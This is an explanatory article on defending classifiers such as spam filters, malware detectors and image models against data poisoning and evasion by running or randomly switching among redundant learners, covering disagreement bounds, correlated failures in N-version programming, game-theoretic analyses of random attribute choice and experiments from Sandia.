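# Arrays of Redundant Learners as a Defence Against Data Manipulation

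## What the defence is and what it defends against

An array of redundant learners is a defence for machine-learning systems whose data an adversary can alter. The defender trains several learners for the same task, each on different attributes of the data, and runs them side by side or switches between them. An alteration that misleads one learner may not mislead the others, and a rise in disagreement between them signals that the data has changed. Farchi, Shehory and Barash proposed this form of the array in *Defending via strategic ML selection* (2019). Their reasoning draws on earlier work on redundant software, learning from unlabelled data, and game theory.

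### Learners, attributes and manipulation

A learner is a learning algorithm together with the model it produces from training data. The training data are past records with known answers, called labels. The model assigns a label to each new record. An attribute, or feature, is one measured property of a record. In a spam filter, each record is an email and the label is "spam" or "legitimate". The attributes might be the words in the message, the number of links and the age of the sender's internet domain.

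Training-time manipulation, or poisoning, alters the data a learner trains on. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter every week on messages users have marked. A spammer opens a few thousand accounts, sends advertisements to them and marks all the advertisements as legitimate. The next week's model lets similar advertisements through to every customer until the provider finds the bad records and retrains.

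Test-time manipulation, or evasion, alters the input without changing the model. The same spammer might misspell the telltale words and paste a few paragraphs of a newspaper article under the advertisement, so that the message resembles ordinary mail on the attributes the filter checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places evasion and poisoning among the most widely studied attacks.

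A filter with one learner and one set of attributes makes both jobs easier. Once the spammer has worked out which attributes most affect the filter's decisions, there are no other learners or attribute sets to work out.

### Two ways to use an array

When the learners run concurrently, each one processes every input, and the defender compares their answers or takes a vote. With five learners, an attacker has to fool three on the same input to overturn the majority, and all five into giving the same wrong answer to avoid any disagreement.

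The voting rule affects both the errors an array makes and how many learners an attacker must fool. In *Waste not*, Marques, Rhode and Gashi (2021) combined the answers of 37 neural networks, in groups of up to ten, on 4,066 programs, a little under half of them malicious. A single network caught 55% of the malware on average. When one vote out of ten was enough to raise the alarm, the groups caught 83%, but they also stopped more harmless software. When the alarm needed all ten votes, the share of harmless programs that passed rose from 82% to 96%, but more malware was missed. A malware author must fool all ten networks to get past the one-vote alarm, but only one to get past the unanimous alarm. Nobody attacked these networks, however, and all of them used the same ten measurements of machine activity, so the figures describe ordinary errors.

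A defender who compares answers without voting needs a safe fallback for when they differ. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors handled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself after a set delay if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Similarly, a mail provider could hold a message for a person to read when its learners disagree.

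Under a switching policy, only one learner is in use at a time, chosen by a timetable, a random draw or a rule that reacts to signs of trouble. The attacker must guess which learner will handle the input or find a manipulation that works on all of them. A manipulation that works on a learner other than the one it was designed for is said to transfer, and how often this happens has to be measured by experiment. Switching takes less computing than running the learners concurrently, but it produces no second answer to compare, so a successful attack does not by itself raise an alarm.

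### Why the learners should agree

Comparing the learners' answers is useful only if they mostly agree when the data are sound. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) gives the clearest account of when they should agree, although it does not consider an attacker. It describes records whose attributes split into two sets, each sufficient by itself to determine the label. Its example is the classification of university web pages. One set contains the words on the page, and the other contains the words in links on other pages that point to it. "Research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does a link that reads "my advisor".

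If each set of words is sufficient to determine a page's label, there is a correct rule for the words on the page and another for the words in links to it, and the two rules agree on every page in natural data. If the page's owner rewrites it to look like something else, the words on the page change, but the links, which other people wrote, stay the same. Natural data would never contain this combination, and two good learners will label it differently.

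Real learners only approximate the correct rules, so they sometimes disagree even on untouched data, and the defender watches for a change in how often they do. The argument also assumes that the attacker can't alter both sets of attributes, but a page owner who can plant links on other sites can. False labels are worse because they can mislead the whole array at once. In the poisoning example above, the spammer's marks go into the training data of every learner that uses those records, whatever attributes it looks at.

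### What disagreement proves

Let *a* be the error rate of learner A, *b* the error rate of learner B, and *d* their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Each input has one correct label. If A and B give different labels, they cannot both be right, so at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore falls on an input where A errs or B errs, and the share of such inputs is at most *a* + *b*. Hence

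*d* ≤ *a* + *b*.

If both error rates were below *d*/2, their sum would be below *d*, which the inequality rules out. So at least one learner errs on *d*/2 or more of the inputs. The defender can measure *d* by counting, without knowing any correct labels, and the proof holds regardless of how the learners work or how many labels there are. But the defender cannot tell from *d* alone which learner has the high error rate.

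When two learners come from the same algorithm, the lower bound on error can be slightly tighter. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake studied pairs of models that one algorithm produces from independently drawn training sets, with two possible labels. They proved that the algorithm's average error is at least (1 − √(1 − 2*d*))/2. At a disagreement rate *d* of 9.5%, this lower bound is 5%, compared with 4.75% from the simple inequality. Their upper bound at the same rate is 95%, which is too loose to be useful.

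That upper bound is useless because low disagreement does not imply low error. Madani and colleagues give the example of a learner whose output is constant. Two spam filters that pass every message never disagree, but they miss all the spam. A learner that memorises its training data and gives a constant answer everywhere else will also have low training error. When Madani and colleagues ran tests on text and other standard data sets, disagreement did not tend to underestimate error greatly, but nobody was trying to make the models wrong in the same way.

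*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, gives sufficient conditions for inferring that two rules are accurate from their agreement. The two sets of attributes, one for each rule, must be independent of each other once the label is fixed, so that only the label connects them. If the rules then agree often enough on each label, over a large enough sample, they must be tracking the label. The guarantee holds only up to a relabelling, because two filters that both swap "spam" and "legitimate" agree perfectly, and it takes a few labelled examples to detect the swap. An attacker who alters both sets of attributes in step creates a connection between them that does not run through the label, so the guarantee no longer applies.

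### Two learners with 5% errors

For two possible labels the inequality becomes an equation. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two such classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write *c* for the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Then

*d* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

If two learners each err independently on 5% of inputs, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, so they disagree on 5 + 5 − 0.5 = 9.5%.

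Now suppose an attacker alters a tenth of the inputs in a way that makes A always wrong and has no effect on B. B is still right on 95% of the altered inputs, so the two disagree on 95% of them, or 9.5% of all inputs. They still disagree on 9.5% of the unaltered inputs, which is 8.55% of all inputs. In total, they disagree on about 18% of inputs.

Suppose instead that the manipulation always fools both learners. They then agree on the wrong answer throughout the altered tenth of the data, and any disagreement comes from the untouched nine-tenths. The disagreement rate, which serves as the alarm, falls to about 8.6% even though each learner's error rate has nearly tripled.

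| Situation | Error of A | Error of B | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| A tenth of inputs altered, A always fooled | 14.5% | 5% | 0.7% | 18.05% |
| A tenth of inputs altered, both always fooled | 14.5% | 14.5% | 10.2% | 8.55% |
| No attack, but a tenth of inputs now unfamiliar to both | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 13.55% |

The last row shows drift without an attacker. It assumes that a tenth of the inputs are of a new kind, on which each learner does no better than an independent coin toss. Disagreement rises by four points, and the figure alone cannot distinguish this from a moderately successful attack. Drift can also lower disagreement. Madani and colleagues found that disagreement falls when the task gets easier, so a run of easy inputs could hide an attack.

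In principle, a defender could also treat an unexpected fall as a warning, but the fall is small. If the true rate is 9.5%, the rate measured over 1,000 inputs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The drop to 8.6% is about one standard deviation, while the rise to 18% is about nine.

A third learner, C, helps to locate the fault. If errors are independent, the equation above rearranges to 1 − 2*d* = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*), and there is one such equation for each of the three pairs. Platanios and colleagues show that these equations give every learner's error rate exactly, as long as each learner does better than chance. In the attack that fools only A, learner C disagrees with A on 18.05% of inputs and with B on 9.5%, and the equations correctly give error rates of 14.5% for A and 5% for the other two. But if the attack fools all three, every pair disagrees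 on 8.55% of inputs, and the same calculation gives each learner an error rate of about 4.5%, when the true rate is 14.5%. The learners appear to have improved because the attack has made their errors dependent, and the method assumes independence.

### Why errors coincide

Independence is a poor assumption even without an attacker. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two should hardly ever fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in full in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all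 27 on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher than independence predicts.

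Some of the shared mistakes were geometric. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot the angle of 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the idiosyncratic errors and leave the shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Advocates of the method still disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

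*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 accepted programs, in three programming languages, failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same error, computing the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. A vote among three masks a mistake that only one member makes, but not one that two members share.

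Trained models show the same tendency. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) report that when a neural network is trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, the two resulting networks disagree at a rate close to their error rate. In principle, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. For two classifiers with two labels and equal error rates, the equation *d* = *a* + *b* − 2*c* then implies that about half of each network's errors are shared with the other. Giving the learners different attributes is meant to reduce that share. Any remaining overlap matters more under attack than random testing suggests, because an attacker can search for inputs on which every learner fails.

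*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten ways to measure the overlap. The disagreement measure is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers is correct, which with two labels is the same as *d*. The double-fault measure is the share on which both are wrong, *c* above. The Q statistic is a fraction. Its numerator is the share on which both are right times the share on which both are wrong, minus the product of the two shares on which only one is right. Its denominator is the sum of the same two products. Q runs from −1 to 1, and its expected value is 0 when errors are independent. In the worked example, Q is 0 before the attack, stays at 0 when the attack fools only A, and rises to 0.96 when it fools both.

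A defender cannot use Q or the double fault as an alarm during an attack, because computing either one requires the correct labels, which the defender does not have. The defender can still measure disagreement, but disagreement alone is a weak guide to safety. Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that diversity measures are much use for building ensembles. In one of their examples, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the majority is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the majority always wrong, yet a standard diversity measure based on how the votes split is at its maximum in both cases.

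### Switching as a game

A switching policy relies on the attacker's uncertainty, which game theory can describe. A game is defined by each player's options and the payoffs for every combination of choices. It is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who always picks the same option has a pure strategy, and one who picks at random with fixed probabilities has a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Farchi and colleagues analyse the choice of attributes in these terms.

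Suppose the defender uses learner A or learner B in each round, the attacker can tamper with the attributes of only one of them, and the attacker wins a point from the defender whenever the tampering hits the learner in use. A defender who always uses A loses every round once the attacker notices, but choosing by a fair coin toss reduces this to half the rounds on average, whichever learner the attacker picks. If the attacker also tosses a coin, neither side can do better by favouring A or B, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the defender's expected loss is half a point a round.

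All of this assumes that tampering aimed at A has no effect on B. If tampering aimed at either learner also succeeds against the other with probability *t*, the coin tosses are still an equilibrium, but the expected loss rises to (1 + *t*)/2. When *t* is 0.8, the attacker wins nine rounds in ten on average.

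## The 2019 proposal: an array with randomly chosen attributes

In the coin-toss game, the defender chooses once between two learners. Farchi and colleagues analyse a larger version, in which the defender makes many such choices at once, one for each group of related attributes. Their paper is from a January 2019 workshop on dependable and secure machine learning at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI, and they call it a study in its early stages. They solve the simplest form of the game, check one assumption on images and sketch an unfinished extension.

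### The game

The defender divides the *n* attributes of a data set into *k* groups, B₁ to Bₖ, with each attribute in exactly one group. Attributes are correlated with the others in their group but not with those in other groups. A benefits agency might put taxable income and home ownership in one group, because people with higher incomes more often own their homes. The defender then picks one attribute from each group and trains a learner on those *k* attributes. The model assumes that the learner does about equally well whichever attributes the defender picks.

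The redundancy here differs from that in Blum and Mitchell's web pages, where either set of words was enough to label a page. In this game a learner needs attributes from every group, and the spare ones are within the groups.

The attacker also picks one attribute from each group and alters it. Neither side sees the other's picks. The attacker's payoff is the number of groups in which the two picks match, and the defender loses the same amount.

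Suppose both sides pick at random, with equal chances for every attribute in a group. Write |Bᵢ| for the number of attributes in group *i*. The chance that both sides pick one particular attribute is (1/|Bᵢ|)². They could coincide on any of |Bᵢ| attributes, so the chance of a match in the group is |Bᵢ| × (1/|Bᵢ|)² = 1/|Bᵢ|. Adding up the groups gives the expected payment:

*V* = 1/|B₁| + 1/|B₂| + … + 1/|Bₖ|.

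This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing plans alone. When the defender picks at random, whichever attribute the attacker alters in group *i*, the defender has picked it with probability 1/|Bᵢ|. The attacker therefore earns *V* on average under every plan. The same argument works for the defender when the attacker picks at random.

Random choice limits the expected payment to *V* against anyone who alters one attribute per group without seeing the picks, because the calculation for the attacker's other plans holds for any plan, rational or not. The defender's position is therefore better than Farchi and colleagues suggest when they caution that the defender has no reason to change strategy as long as the attacker doesn't change either, and that real attackers may not be rational. If an irrational attacker alters the same attribute every time, a defender who notices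 can take advantage by no longer using it.

The formula also shows that an array is weak where a group has only one attribute. Such a group adds 1 to the expected payment, compared with 0.1 for a group of ten, because the defender has to use that attribute and the attacker knows it.

### Two small examples

The smallest interesting case has four attributes in two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the attacker alters 1 and 3 while the defender uses 2 and 3, they match on attribute 3 and the defender loses 1. When both pick at random from each group, the defender's expected loss is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. It is still 1 if the attacker always alters 1 and 3 while the defender picks at random.

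The paper's abstract recommends a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the opponent does, if one exists. This game has none. If the defender always uses the same pair of attributes, it loses 2 in every round once the attacker discovers the pair.

For the same reason, the defender must keep the draw secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities, but can match both picks if they become known. If the defender draws attributes once and uses the resulting model for a year, the attacker has a year to work out the picks by sending test inputs. Farchi and colleagues mention that some versions of the game may need a Stackelberg analysis, in which one player moves first and the other responds, but don't carry one out.

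In the second example, each record contains the numbers *x*, 2*x*, *y* and 2*y*, the groups are {*x*, 2*x*} and {*y*, 2*y*}, and the task is to learn the sum *x* + *y*. A learner with *x* and *y* learns to add them, while a learner with 2*x* and 2*y* learns to halve each number first. The attacker squares whichever attributes they pick, and the expected payment is again 1.

If a record has *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, the right answer is 7. An attacker who squares 2*x* and 2*y* changes the record to 3, 36, 4, 64. If the defender's learner uses *x* and 2*y*, it then computes 3 + 64/2 = 35. The change to 2*x* has no effect on this learner because it never uses that attribute.

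There are four possible learners, and on the original record all four give 7. On the altered record they give different answers:

| Attributes in use | Matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | 0 | 7 |
| 2*x*, *y* | 1 | 22 |
| *x*, 2*y* | 1 | 35 |
| 2*x*, 2*y* | 2 | 50 |

A defender who ran all four would know immediately that someone had altered the record, although a vote would not reveal the right answer. Farchi and colleagues mention running learners concurrently and point out that differences between learners can help the defence, but their game covers only switching between them.

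### What the attacker might do to an attribute

Squaring stands in for a realistic attack. The paper also describes a more plausible attack, which poisons the training data by pulling the averages of two classes together. Suppose a spam filter uses the number of links in a message. Half the training messages are spam, and the average is 10 links for spam and 2 for legitimate messages. The attacker knows both averages and aims for the midpoint, 6.

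With probability *ε*, the attacker supplies the next training record in place of a natural one. They draw its number of links from a distribution with an average of 6 and label it "spam" or "legitimate" with equal probability. A share *ε* of the records labelled "spam" then come from the attacker. If *u*₊ is the original spam average and *u* is the midpoint, the new spam average is

(1 − *ε*)*u*₊ + *εu*,

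which is closer to the midpoint by *ε*(*u*₊ − *u*). The average for legitimate messages rises by the same amount, so the gap between the two shrinks by the fraction *ε*. At *ε* = 20%, the averages become 9.2 and 2.8, and the gap falls from 8 links to 6.4.

A filter that splits messages at the midpoint would work exactly as before, because the midpoint is still 6. Farchi and colleagues are concerned with harm at an earlier step, when the defender chooses which attributes to use. The number of links now looks less informative, so the defender may drop it.

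This fits poorly with the game, in which the attacker scores when the defender uses an altered attribute, not when the defender avoids one. The model also assumes that another attribute from the same group will work equally well. The attack could still be useful as preparation. If it removes one attribute from a group of three, the defender picks from the remaining two, and the attacker's chance of matching that pick rises from a third to a half. The random labels on the false records can also mislead the whole array.

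The paper's fullest example is a social security service that pays support to people in need. The service trains a model on records of past eligible and ineligible applicants to help assess new ones. An intermediary office represents applicants and charges a fee for each success, so it has a reason to tamper with the records to make the model approve more people. The right changes might lead the model to treat people with higher incomes as eligible.

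When selecting attributes before training, the service would normally keep only one of a correlated pair, such as income and home ownership. Either would work for learning, but if the office finds out that the service chose home ownership, it needs to tamper with only that attribute. Farchi and colleagues therefore advise the service to choose between the two at random.

How much this helps depends on where the data come from. If income figures come from the tax authority and ownership records from the land registry, the office would have to corrupt both sources to be sure of a match. If both come from a form that the office fills in for its clients, the office can falsify both at once, and it makes no difference which one the service picks.

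### An attacker who alters several attributes in a group

The game allows the attacker one alteration per group, and the defence depends heavily on that limit. If the attacker can alter *b* attributes in a group of |B|, the defender's random pick is among them with probability *b*/|B|, so the group's contribution to the expected payment rises from 1/|B| to *b*/|B|. Random choice by both sides is still an equilibrium, but it protects the defender less. In a group of ten, an attacker who alters five attributes gets a match half the time, and one who alters all ten always does.

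An attacker who can spread a fixed number of alterations freely will concentrate on the smallest groups. Suppose one group has two attributes, another has eight, and the attacker can make two alterations. Altering one attribute in each group yields 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625 matches on average, while altering both attributes in the small group guarantees one match. The defender's best response is still to pick at random within each group, and the only real remedy is to find more attributes for the small group.

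Farchi and colleagues say their analysis does not cover attacks by more than one attacker. Two attackers who coordinate and each alter a different attribute in every group are equivalent to a single attacker with *b* = 2.

Grouping attributes by correlation may make such attacks easier. Attributes are often correlated because they come from the same form, sensor or supplier, and whoever controls that source can alter all of them. A defender would do better with attributes that carry the same information but reach the system by separate routes.

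### The check on images

The scheme needs groups of attributes that can stand in for one another. Farchi and colleagues tested whether such groups exist in Fashion-MNIST, a data set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of fashion products in ten categories. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is an attribute. They drew 1,000 pictures at random, trained a support vector machine (a standard classification algorithm) on 800 of them and tested it on the other 200. Its accuracy with all the pixels was 0.786 ± 0.030.

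They then divided the pixels into groups, drew one pixel at random from each group, and trained and tested the algorithm on only those pixels. They repeated this for every number of groups from 2 to 784. With about 200 or more groups, accuracy was comparable to that on the full pictures. Between 250 and 300 groups, it was 0.77 ± 0.013. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, showed a very similar pattern.

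So a learner can do without nearly two-thirds of the pixels with little loss of accuracy. The experiment is weaker evidence that the pixels in a group are interchangeable, because it draws a new random pixel from each group for every picture. The seventh number in one picture's record might come from the top of the seventh group, and the seventh number in the next picture's from the bottom. In a real array, each learner would use the same pixel from each group in every picture. The experiment trains one learner on scrambled data, so it does not compare learners with different fixed pixels. Fixed pixels might well give better accuracy, since each number would always come from the same pixel, but some choices of pixels could also be much worse than others.

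The standard for "comparable" is also loose. An accuracy near 0.786, measured on 200 pictures, varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the ± 0.030 range Farchi and colleagues use, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

A larger difficulty appears when the group sizes go into the formula for *V*. For a given number of groups, the expected payment is lowest when all groups are the same size. Each group then has *n*/*k* attributes and contributes *k*/*n*, which makes the total *k*²/*n*. With 784 pixels, this gives the following minimum numbers of matches:

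| Groups | Average pixels per group | Expected matches | Share of the learner's pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39.2 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 3.9 | 51 | 26% |
| 250 | 3.1 | 80 | 32% |
| 300 | 2.6 | 115 | 38% |
| 784 | 1 | 784 | 100% |

With 20 groups, the attacker rarely finds a pixel in use, but 20 pixels are too few for comparable accuracy. With 250 groups, the accuracy is good, but the attacker alters about a third of the pixels the learner uses. To do this, they have to change 250 pixels, which is also about a third of the picture. Random choice prevents the attacker from targeting the pixels in use, but they still hit as many as they would by chance.

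Small groups also limit how many learners the array can have without any two sharing a pixel. Each of these learners needs its own pixel from every group, so there cannot be more of them than there are pixels in the smallest group. With 250 groups the maximum is three, which is just enough for a majority vote, and with 300 it is two.

Farchi and colleagues did not simulate an attack, so the experiment provides no evidence that choosing attributes at random reduces the damage from one. They also did not build a disagreement detector or measure how often two learners disagree on untouched pictures. Two learners that each misclassify 23% of pictures could disagree on anywhere from zero to 46% of them, and without a measured baseline a defender cannot choose the disagreement rate that should trigger an alarm. Working disagreement detectors exist for PDF files, Android apps and data streams.

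### What a match costs

The game counts every match as 1, but matches can do very different amounts of damage. In the record with *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, squaring the *x* that a learner uses changes its answer from 7 to 13, while squaring 2*y* changes it to 35. If *x* were 1, squaring it would change nothing. If the attacker squares every *x* in the training data and in all later inputs, and no values are negative, a flexible enough learner could learn to take the square root. The attacker would then get a match every time but cause no errors.

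Counting matches also leaves out how alterations combine. In the four-attribute game, the defender could replace the two separate random picks with a single coin toss between the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The expected number of matches is still 1 whatever the attacker does, so both methods score the same. But an attacker who alters attributes 1 and 4 gets exactly one match in every round against the coin toss. If one altered attribute is enough to spoil the learner's answer, the defence fails every time with the coin toss and three times in four with separate picks.

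With 250 groups the difference matters more. If each of the learner's 250 pixels has a 32% chance of being altered, the chance that none is altered is about 1 in 10⁴². The defence is therefore useless if one bad pixel can mislead the learner, but it may be very good if the learner tolerates bad values in a third of its pixels. Only a simulated attack could show which is true of the support vector machine in the experiment.

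### Attributes of unequal quality

Farchi and colleagues try to bring accuracy into the game in an extension. Let *Q* be the quality of a learner on untouched data, for instance its accuracy, which now depends on the attributes the defender picks. When the attacker misses them all, the defender pays *Q*. When there is at least one match, the defender pays more than *Q*. In the most concrete version, the payment is

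*R* = *Q* + (*Q* − *Q*′),

where *Q*′ is the learner's quality under the attack. The term in brackets is the quality lost to the attack.

The first *Q* is a problem because it makes the payoff rise with the quality of the defender's own learner. The defender wants to minimise the payoff, so a defender who follows the rule would prefer poor attributes.

In an example with one group of two attributes, the learner using the good attribute is right 90% of the time on untouched data and 70% of the time when the attacker has altered that attribute. With the poor attribute, it is right 60% and 50% of the time. The payment *R* that the defender makes is 0.9 or 1.1 with the good attribute, and 0.6 or 0.7 with the poor one. The poor attribute gives the lower payment whatever the attacker does, so using it is the defender's dominant strategy. The attacker always alters it, and the learner is right half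 the time.

Farchi and colleagues remark that one could subtract *Q* from the payment, leaving *Q* − *Q*′, the lost accuracy. This would repair the payment because *Q* varies with the attributes the defender picks, so subtracting it changes the defender's incentives. They present the subtraction as a change for clarity that leaves the game the same, on the grounds that adding a constant to a player's payoffs or rescaling them does not affect the player's choices. That reasoning does not apply here because *Q* is not a constant.

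It does not help enough. The defender now loses 0.2 when the attacker hits the good attribute, 0.1 when the attacker hits the poor one, and nothing when the attacker misses. In equilibrium, the defender uses each attribute with a probability inversely proportional to the loss from a hit on it, so it uses the good one a third of the time and the poor one two-thirds. The learner is right on 63% of inputs. The defender still favours the poor attribute because that attribute has less accuracy to lose. A useless attribute would have none to lose, so a defender who minimised lost accuracy alone would use it every time.

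Counting the errors that remain after the attack, 1 − *Q*′, removes the problem. The table compares the three rules on the same two attributes.

| What the defender minimises | Good attribute: missed / hit | Poor attribute: missed / hit | Defender's choice | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R*, quality plus loss | 0.9 / 1.1 | 0.6 / 0.7 | always the poor one | 50% |
| Lost accuracy, *Q* − *Q*′ | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.1 | the good one a third of the time | 63% |
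| Error rate, 1 − *Q*′ | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.5 | always the good one | 70% |

Under the last rule the defender doesn't randomise at all, because the good attribute is better even when the attacker targets it. Random choice is worthwhile only when the alternatives are close enough in quality. Farchi and colleagues recommend equal probabilities only for methods that perform equally well, and suggest weights for the rest without saying how to set them. Earlier work at Sandia National Laboratories on switching between spam filters included a numerical game with unequal learners. In *StratDef* (2022), a defence for malware detectors, the probabilities are often far from equal and change with the intensity of the attack.

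The extension also allows for chance variation in accuracy. Farchi and colleagues propose a range around the expected value and count an attack as a success only if it pushes the result outside the range. They note that the range should not be symmetrical, since a rise in accuracy is probably good for the defender. Neither refinement covers an attacker who wants particular errors. The office in the social security example profits from wrongful approvals but not from wrongful refusals, so a single accuracy figure does not measure its success.

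### How large the game becomes

The original game is easy to solve because the payoff is a sum with one term for each group, and the two sides' choices in a group affect only that group's term. The expected payoff is therefore the sum of the expected terms, so each side can treat every group as a separate small game. For the Fashion-MNIST images with 250 groups, that means 250 games with about three options each, each solved by picking at random.

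The extended game does not split in this way. The quality of a learner depends on all its attributes together, and the damage from two alterations need not be the sum of the damage from each. The defender has to consider every complete set of picks as a separate pure strategy. The number of pure strategies is the product of the group sizes,

*p* = |B₁| × |B₂| × … × |Bₖ|,

and the attacker has the same number. Four attributes in two pairs give *p* = 4. Twenty pairs give about a million, and 250 groups of three give roughly 10¹¹⁹.

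Farchi and colleagues give a worst-case time on the order of *p*³ for solving the game with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems. For twenty pairs, that is about 10¹⁸ steps. Before solving the game, the defender would also have to find the payoffs by measuring the learner's accuracy for every combination of the defender's and the attacker's picks. In practice, a defender would train a handful of learners and solve the game among those, so the equilibrium would apply only to the attacks the defender had included.

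The paper suggests that a defender who sees quality fall over time could update the game with the new figures and solve it again. The passage ends with the letters "TBC".

### Later work

The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper by Farchi and colleagues only as a 2019 preprint. Later that year, *Defending Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Jenkins, 2019) described a similar defence for a system that identifies who wrote a text. The defence switches at random between feature masks, each of which determines the attributes the system uses.

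*Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (2020), a later paper by the same team, describes a poisoning attack that random attribute choice does not address, because it only deletes records from the training data. According to its abstract, poisoning attacks usually target one specific learner and are ineffective against others. That limitation would help an array, but the omission attack succeeded against a variety of learning algorithms with a fairly low budget. The abstract does not mention learners with different attributes, but a deleted record is missing for every learner that would have trained on it. In the 2019 game the attacker must guess which attributes the defender will use, but an attacker who deletes whole records does not need to.

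## Sandia's spam and malware filters: how to switch between learners

In the 2019 game the attacker guesses which attributes the defender uses and never finds out whether the guess was right. Real spammers send test messages, see which ones arrive and adapt. Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, had already studied an array under that kind of pressure at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Their report collects several papers, two of which describe the same three steps:

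1. Divide the attributes at random into *K* subsets, which may overlap.
2. Train one classifier on each subset.
3. Switch between the classifiers at random while the system is running.

The method works only if the attributes are highly redundant, as they are in email. Colbaugh and Glass assembled about 128,000 messages from 1999 to 2006, with a vocabulary of more than 250,000 words. They combined the word counts into fewer attributes, each a weighted sum of many counts. A naive Bayes filter, a widely used statistical spam filter, was about 97% accurate on the training messages whether it had 100,000 attributes or five.

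### Hiding the active classifier

Colbaugh and Glass model the contest between defender and attacker as a repeated game in which only the defender knows which classifier is active. The defender may switch classifiers at certain times. Between those times, the attacker observes how the system treats messages, estimates which classifier is active and alters the next messages to beat it. The defender can consider the whole history before switching again, and aims to minimise the error rate.

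According to their theorem, the defender's best policy is to ignore the history and, at every permitted time, draw one of the *K* classifiers with equal probability. The theorem assumes that every classifier works well until attackers have studied it, and that attackers are skilled enough to greatly reduce the accuracy of each. The classifiers do not have to be equally accurate.

The proof adapts a result from control theory about systems with a hidden setting. One player tries to steer the system without seeing the setting, and the player who controls the setting does best by keeping the other as uncertain about it as possible, which means choosing each setting with equal probability. Colbaugh and Glass also argue intuitively that using the best classifier more often gives attackers more chances to study it, so in the long run it becomes less effective than the others.

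Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) state the theorem in a more general form in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*. Equal probabilities are optimal if the attackers adapt well or if the classifiers are equally good, and they remain nearly optimal as these conditions weaken. To look for evidence that attackers adapt sensibly, they tracked the five most important attributes in each of six collections of spam, phishing messages and malware over time. In 28 of the 30 cases, the values for malicious items had moved towards those typical of harmless ones.

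### The experiments

For the spam test, Colbaugh and Glass took the oldest 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages and reduced them to 20 combined attributes. They trained one filter on all 20 and a switching pair of filters on random subsets of ten. They computed the most damaging attack on each defence. The attack makes the same changes to every spam message, with a penalty for large changes because a heavily altered message no longer carries the advertisement. The attack on the switching pair accounts for both filters.

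A second version of the test varied the strength of the attack, with 1 representing the largest attack in the real spam data. Another test used records of 1,000 normal network connections and 1,000 denial-of-service attacks from KDD Cup 99, a public data set. The fixed classifier used 30 attributes, and each member of the switching pair used 15.

| Test | Attack | Fixed classifier | Random switching between two |
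|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, first version | none | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Spam, first version | optimised | 66.1% | 86.8% |
| Spam, second version | strength 1 | about 65% | about 90% |
| Spam, second version | strength 1.5 | 54% | about 80% |
| Network intrusion | strong | 50% | at least 90% |

Half the items in each test are malicious, and the attack alters only those, so an accuracy near 50% means that almost all the malicious items get through. If the two defences still classify 98.4% and 96.2% of legitimate mail correctly, the fixed filter catches only about 10% of the spam at strength 1.5, and the switching pair catches about 64%.

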